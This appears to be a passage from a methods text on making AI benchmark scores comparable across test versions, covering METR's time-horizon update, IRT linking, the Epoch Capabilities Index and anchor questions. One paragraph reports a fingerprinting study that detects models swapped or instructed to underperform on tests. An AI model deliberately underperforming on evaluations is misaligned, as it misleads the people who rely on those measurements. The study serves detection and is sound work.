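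Everything else in the evaluation needs a version number. Costa labels a benchmark result with seven items: the model, the benchmark, its version, the prompt or agent protocol, the inference budget, the judge or scoring rule, and the date.

The analysis code belongs on the list too. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the statistical model behind its time horizons lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. Measured progress therefore shrank, although no model had attempted a new task.

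### Run old and new models under both protocols

When a test eventually has to change, the tester should run at least one older and one newer model under both the old and new protocols. This fills in all four cells of the invented laboratory's table while that is still possible.

METR did this on a small scale in January 2026, when it replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon test with version 1.1. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. METR (2026) ran three models with every combination of task set and software. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

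| Tasks and software | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | o3 divided by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 | 56 | 94 | 10 |
| Old tasks, Inspect | 6.0 | 59 | 78 | 13 |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 6 | 56 | 116 | 19 |
| New tasks, Inspect | 5 | 57 | 119 | 24 |

The new tasks nearly doubled o3's advantage over GPT-4o with either program, while the new software raised it by about a quarter. METR likewise attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and to chance. The intervals around these horizons are wide (3 to 10 minutes for GPT-4o in the last row), so the split between tasks and software is approximate. But without the crossed runs, someone might have divided o3's new horizon by GPT-4o's old one and got 13, which is not o3's advantage under either complete version of the test.

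The tester of a question-and-answer benchmark might plan to switch from one-letter answers to free reasoning, with a new rule for extracting the answer, and to add some new questions.

| Part of the plan | Number |
|---|---|
| Models: two older, two newer, and two with public weights as permanent anchors | 6 |
| Protocols: old and new | 2 |
| Prompt wordings in each protocol | 4 |
| Inference budgets | 2 |
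| Questions: 300 old ones as anchors and 100 new ones | 400 |

The total is 6 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 400 = 38,400 answers, 16 times as many as with one protocol, prompt and budget. If a fifth of each model's answers again change between right and wrong, the standard error of the format-by-generation interaction is about √(0.2 / 400), or 2.2 points, for one prompt and budget. This is the same as the standard error of a single model's change, because averaging two models in each generation halves the variance and subtracting one generation's average from the other's doubles it. An interaction of 6 points would still be detectable.

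Suppose the results are as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Protocol and budget | Older models | Newer models | Matched gain | Range over the four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol, small budget | 50 | 56 | 6 | 4 to 9 |
| Old protocol, large budget | 51 | 59 | 8 | 5 to 11 |
| New protocol, small budget | 54 | 59 | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| New protocol, large budget | 56 | 69 | 13 | 11 to 15 |

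The tester should report that the newer models lead by 5 to 13 points depending on the protocol and budget, and by 3 to 15 points with single prompts. Comparing the newer models' latest score with the older models' original score would give a lead of 19 points, which is larger than the lead in any matched comparison.

If 38,400 answers are too many, the tester can divide the questions into four groups and use a different wording for each group, keeping the same division for every model. This reduces the total to 9,600 answers and still averages over wordings, but it measures each wording less precisely.

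Agent evaluations need a smaller test plan. Running four models with two scaffolds on 50 tasks, with three attempts at each, takes 1,200 runs, while METR's standard test takes about 1,000 runs and one to two weeks for a single model. The tester can often measure the effect of the budget without extra runs by recording when each long run first solved the task, provided the agent does not adjust its behaviour to the limit.

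### Linking through shared models or shared questions

Full crossing is sometimes impossible, for instance when hundreds of models have results on an old test. The fallback is linking, which converts scores from one scale to another using questions or test-takers that the two tests share.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used shared test-takers. They split large benchmarks into subsets of questions and fitted an IRT model to each subset separately, which gave every subset its own ability scale. Because all the models had answered all the questions, the scales could be aligned using means and standard deviations. In terms of the shared models' abilities, the conversion is

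ability on scale 1 = A × (ability on scale 2) + B

where A is the ratio of the two standard deviations and B makes the averages agree. If the shared models have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the first scale, and −0.3 and 0.8 on the second, then A is 1.25 and B is 0.575. A new model with an ability of 0.5 on the second scale gets 1.2 on the first.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, used shared questions to let a set of benchmarks grow without re-running old models. Their method, fixed-parameter calibration, is standard in human testing:

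1. Fit an IRT model to the first benchmark using the answers of a set of reference models.
2. Group questions with similar properties and keep the most representative one from each group as an anchor.
3. When a new benchmark arrives, estimate the properties of its questions while holding the old anchors' properties fixed, then choose anchors from the new questions too.
4. Give each new model only the anchors, estimate its abilities, and use them to predict its score on the full benchmarks.

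Holding the anchors fixed keeps abilities estimated last year comparable with this year's, because re-estimating everything whenever a benchmark is added would shift the scale.

Habba and colleagues tested the method on 395 models with the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models with the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, which is 1% of the questions in HellaSwag, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The error did not grow as more datasets were added.

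At 100 questions, the method ranked models only slightly better than a simple average over randomly chosen questions. On the leaderboard, its correlation with the full ranking was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the simple average, and on MMLU both reached 0.98. The choice of anchors mattered more. Picking the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones gave much larger errors, because those questions covered too little of the range. On the leaderboard, predictions became reliable only with about 100 reference models, and 25 were too few.

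If two models' errors are independent, an average error of 2 to 3 points per model becomes roughly 3 to 4 points for the difference between them. That is accurate enough to detect a gain of 15 points but not one of 3.

Habba and colleagues also added the datasets in random order to imitate the passage of time, which is different from calibrating on one generation of models and testing the next. Li, Tang and colleagues did check their question properties on newer models and report that they carried over reasonably well. Even with these results, evaluations still need a fixed format, because a new layout that made every anchor easier would be mistaken for greater ability.

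### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of questions. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), Ho and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and put around 40 benchmarks on one scale. The method uses the two-parameter IRT curve, with a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark.

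Two models' capabilities can then be compared even if the models share no benchmark, as long as other models with overlapping benchmarks link them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a note on Anthropic's use of the method, lists this tolerance for missing scores as one of the method's advantages.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and a new model scores 50% on a hard one with a difficulty of 2. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the models' capabilities are 0 and 2. The hard benchmark's difficulty is estimated from the scores of models run on both benchmarks. For example, a model with a capability of 1 scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one.

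The formula has no term for the prompt, scaffold or budget. Suppose a better scaffold adds 0.5 to the log-odds of success on the hard benchmark, so the new model scores 62%. If the connecting model also had the better scaffold, the benchmark's estimated difficulty falls to 1.5 and the new model's estimated capability stays at 2. If the connecting model had the old scaffold, the difficulty stays at 2 and the new model's capability rises to 2.5. In that case, the scaffold alone would increase the progress measured by the index by a quarter.

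So the index can include results from different settings, as long as the differences are unrelated to the age of the model or shared by all models on a benchmark. That is a strong assumption, because Epoch AI runs only some of the benchmarks and the newest models often come with new scaffolds and larger budgets. Averaging over many benchmarks will cancel out accidental differences, but not a general shift toward better elicitation. A separate index computed only from runs with fixed settings would show how much the assumption matters.

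The index is also a relative scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Two leaderboards with one name

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard changed its tests without a link between the old and new scores. Its first version averaged scores on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande and GSM8K. In 2024, a second version replaced all six with harder benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH, and rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero. A raw score of 40% became 20 on a test with four options, since (40 − 25) / 75 = 0.2, and 33 on a test with ten.

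Averages of 65 on the first version and 35 on the second therefore cannot show which model is better. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed the versions as two separate studies. He also criticises plain averages within a version, because they give hard and easy questions equal weight.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, gives a similar example. It compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro. The later group scored markedly higher, even though its test was meant to be harder. Because the groups have no model in common, we cannot tell from the averages whether the models improved, questions leaked, or the test is becoming less useful as a measure.

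Hugging Face could have made scores from the two versions comparable by running a few dozen models, across the whole range of ability, on both and publishing a conversion between the two sets of scores. Keeping one old benchmark alongside the new ones for a year would also have helped.

### How good is METR's link?

A conversion is only as good as the models behind it. Costa examined two links in an audit of the public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026. He fitted

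g(new score) = α + β × g(old score)

where g is the chosen scale, such as the logarithm. If β is 1, the new test shifts every score by the same amount on that scale, and gains carry over unchanged. If β is larger, the new test stretches the gains.

Seven models had time horizons on both versions of METR's test. On a logarithmic scale, the slope (β) relating version 1.1 horizons to version 1.0 horizons was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a tenfold gain on version 1.0 would be about a sixteenfold gain on version 1.1 (10^1.206). This matters beyond METR because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record came from METR's programme.

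When METR re-estimated models' time horizons on a larger set of tasks, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the larger set an improvement.

But a single slope is a doubtful summary of the change. A line through the seven pairs of horizons in METR's January table has a slope of 1.26, but without the two versions of GPT-4 the slope is 1.03. The five newer models' horizons rose by about 23% on average, with no clear stretching, and nearly all the rest of the change comes from GPT-4. Costa, using later values that include the March correction, dropped one model at a time and got slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, but that check always keeps at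 least one version of GPT-4 in the data.

The version 1.0 data also has a gap between the two GPT-4 models, with horizons of 5 and 9 minutes, and the next model, at 56. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which largely determines the slope, may reflect quite a small change in performance.

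Costa's other link uses six models with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Here the result depends on the scale:

| Scale | Slope β |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (based on the bell curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

On the log-odds scale, MMLU-Pro looks like MMLU made harder by a constant amount. In percentage points, a 10-point gain on MMLU goes with a 13-point gain on MMLU-Pro. Log-odds suit scores bounded at 0 and 100, but even on that scale the interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. The two tests also differ in content and in how much reasoning they require, so no conversion makes them interchangeable.

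Both links are so small that they can reliably detect only large distortions. Each would have an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 0.25. Costa estimates that detecting a difference of 0.10 would require 31 common systems for the METR link and 23 for the MMLU link, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

A better choice of systems can reduce these numbers, because the standard error of a slope is

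noise / √(sum of squared distances of the old scores from their mean)

Doubling the spread of the old scores halves the error in the slope with the same number of models. Models at both ends of the range give the most precise slope, but the tester also needs some in the middle to see whether a straight line fits. For METR, a few models with horizons between 10 and 50 minutes would have been especially useful.

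Relative gains are less sensitive than absolute levels to one kind of error. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), different treatments of the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, that factor cancels when one model's horizon is divided by another's.

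### Models that disappear or change

METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR kept their old horizons and combined them with the new ones, which gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, the same as before. This match is only weak evidence that the scale is unchanged, because the earliest models were never run on the new version. If their horizons would have fallen as GPT-4's did, the true trend on version 1.1 is faster than this estimate.

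The simplest remedy is to run the bridge comparison before a model's shutdown date. METR did this for o1-preview and an early GPT-4, running both models on the new tasks with the old software before the models were withdrawn. Testers should also keep every answer so that they can rescore it with a later extraction rule or judge.

Models with public weights are better anchors, since nobody can withdraw a copy the tester has saved. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of them repeatedly. None of the 35 open-weight systems in his record had a METR horizon, although METR had measured some, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, before version 1.1 came out. Open-weight models usually lag behind the best closed models, so such a panel cannot anchor the top of the scale.

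A company can also change a model without changing its name. Rivera, Shah and colleagues looked for such changes using 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 safety questions. An overall ability score detects them poorly, because different models can have nearly the same ability. The study found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test could not tell apart, yet the models in a typical pair disagreed on 1,052 questions. A "fingerprint" of a model's earlier answers to particular questions works better, catching 94% to 97% of test runs in which the researchers had swapped the model or told it to underperform throughout.

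Testers can combine the fingerprint with a saved open-weight model as a control. If only the hosted model's answers change, the service has probably changed. If both models' answers change, testers should suspect the testing software.

### Questions that wear out

Anchor questions stop working when every new model gets them right. METR described its task set as nearly saturated in a February report (2026), and now warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on version 1.1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is a further update. It adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

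The remedy is to add harder questions while the old ones still separate some of the models, so that each version overlaps with the next. However, each conversion between versions adds error. If each has an independent error of 2 points, three in a row have an error of 2 × √3, or about 3.5 points. The difficulty of harder questions can also be less well measured. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

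Leaked questions make new models look better on the anchors than they are, which distorts a link in the opposite direction from saturated questions. Testers can keep part of the set private, as METR does by using only providers that agree not to retain its private tasks. They can also compare gains on old and new questions. In the plan above, suppose the newer models lead by 12 points on the 300 old questions and by 5 on the 100 new ones. The old questions may have leaked, or the new ones may be less sensitive to the ability being tested. The tester should check the older models' scores on both sets and read the questions with the largest differences before reusing them as anchors.

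### Cost and missing answers

Adaptive testing can shorten repeated runs. After each answer, the program estimates the model's ability and picks a question that is informative at that level, stopping when the estimate is precise enough. Li, Tang and colleagues needed only 41 questions to estimate ability on a HellaSwag set of 5,600. But each model gets different questions, so the comparison depends entirely on how the questions were calibrated. Giving every model a common set of anchor questions would provide a check on that calibration.

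Switching from average accuracy to estimated ability itself changes the scale. In the study by Li, Tang and colleagues, 23% to 31% of the more than 3,000 models moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Testers who make the switch should publish both measures for the same models.

Linking through questions, finding leaks and re-marking old answers all require a record of each model's answer to each question, not just average scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that publishing these records become the norm. Its repository, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Each record stores the original question separately from the exact prompt the model received, and also includes the model's settings and the score. A later tester can therefore tell whether two results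 came from the same format.

Coverage is still uneven, with between 11 and 252 models per dataset. Eleven models are far too few for a DIF test, though they may be enough to compare averages.

Publishing questions and answers also makes leaks more likely. A tester can release the scores with code numbers in place of the questions, and publish the questions once they are retired from the test. Outsiders could then check a link or recompute a matched gain immediately.
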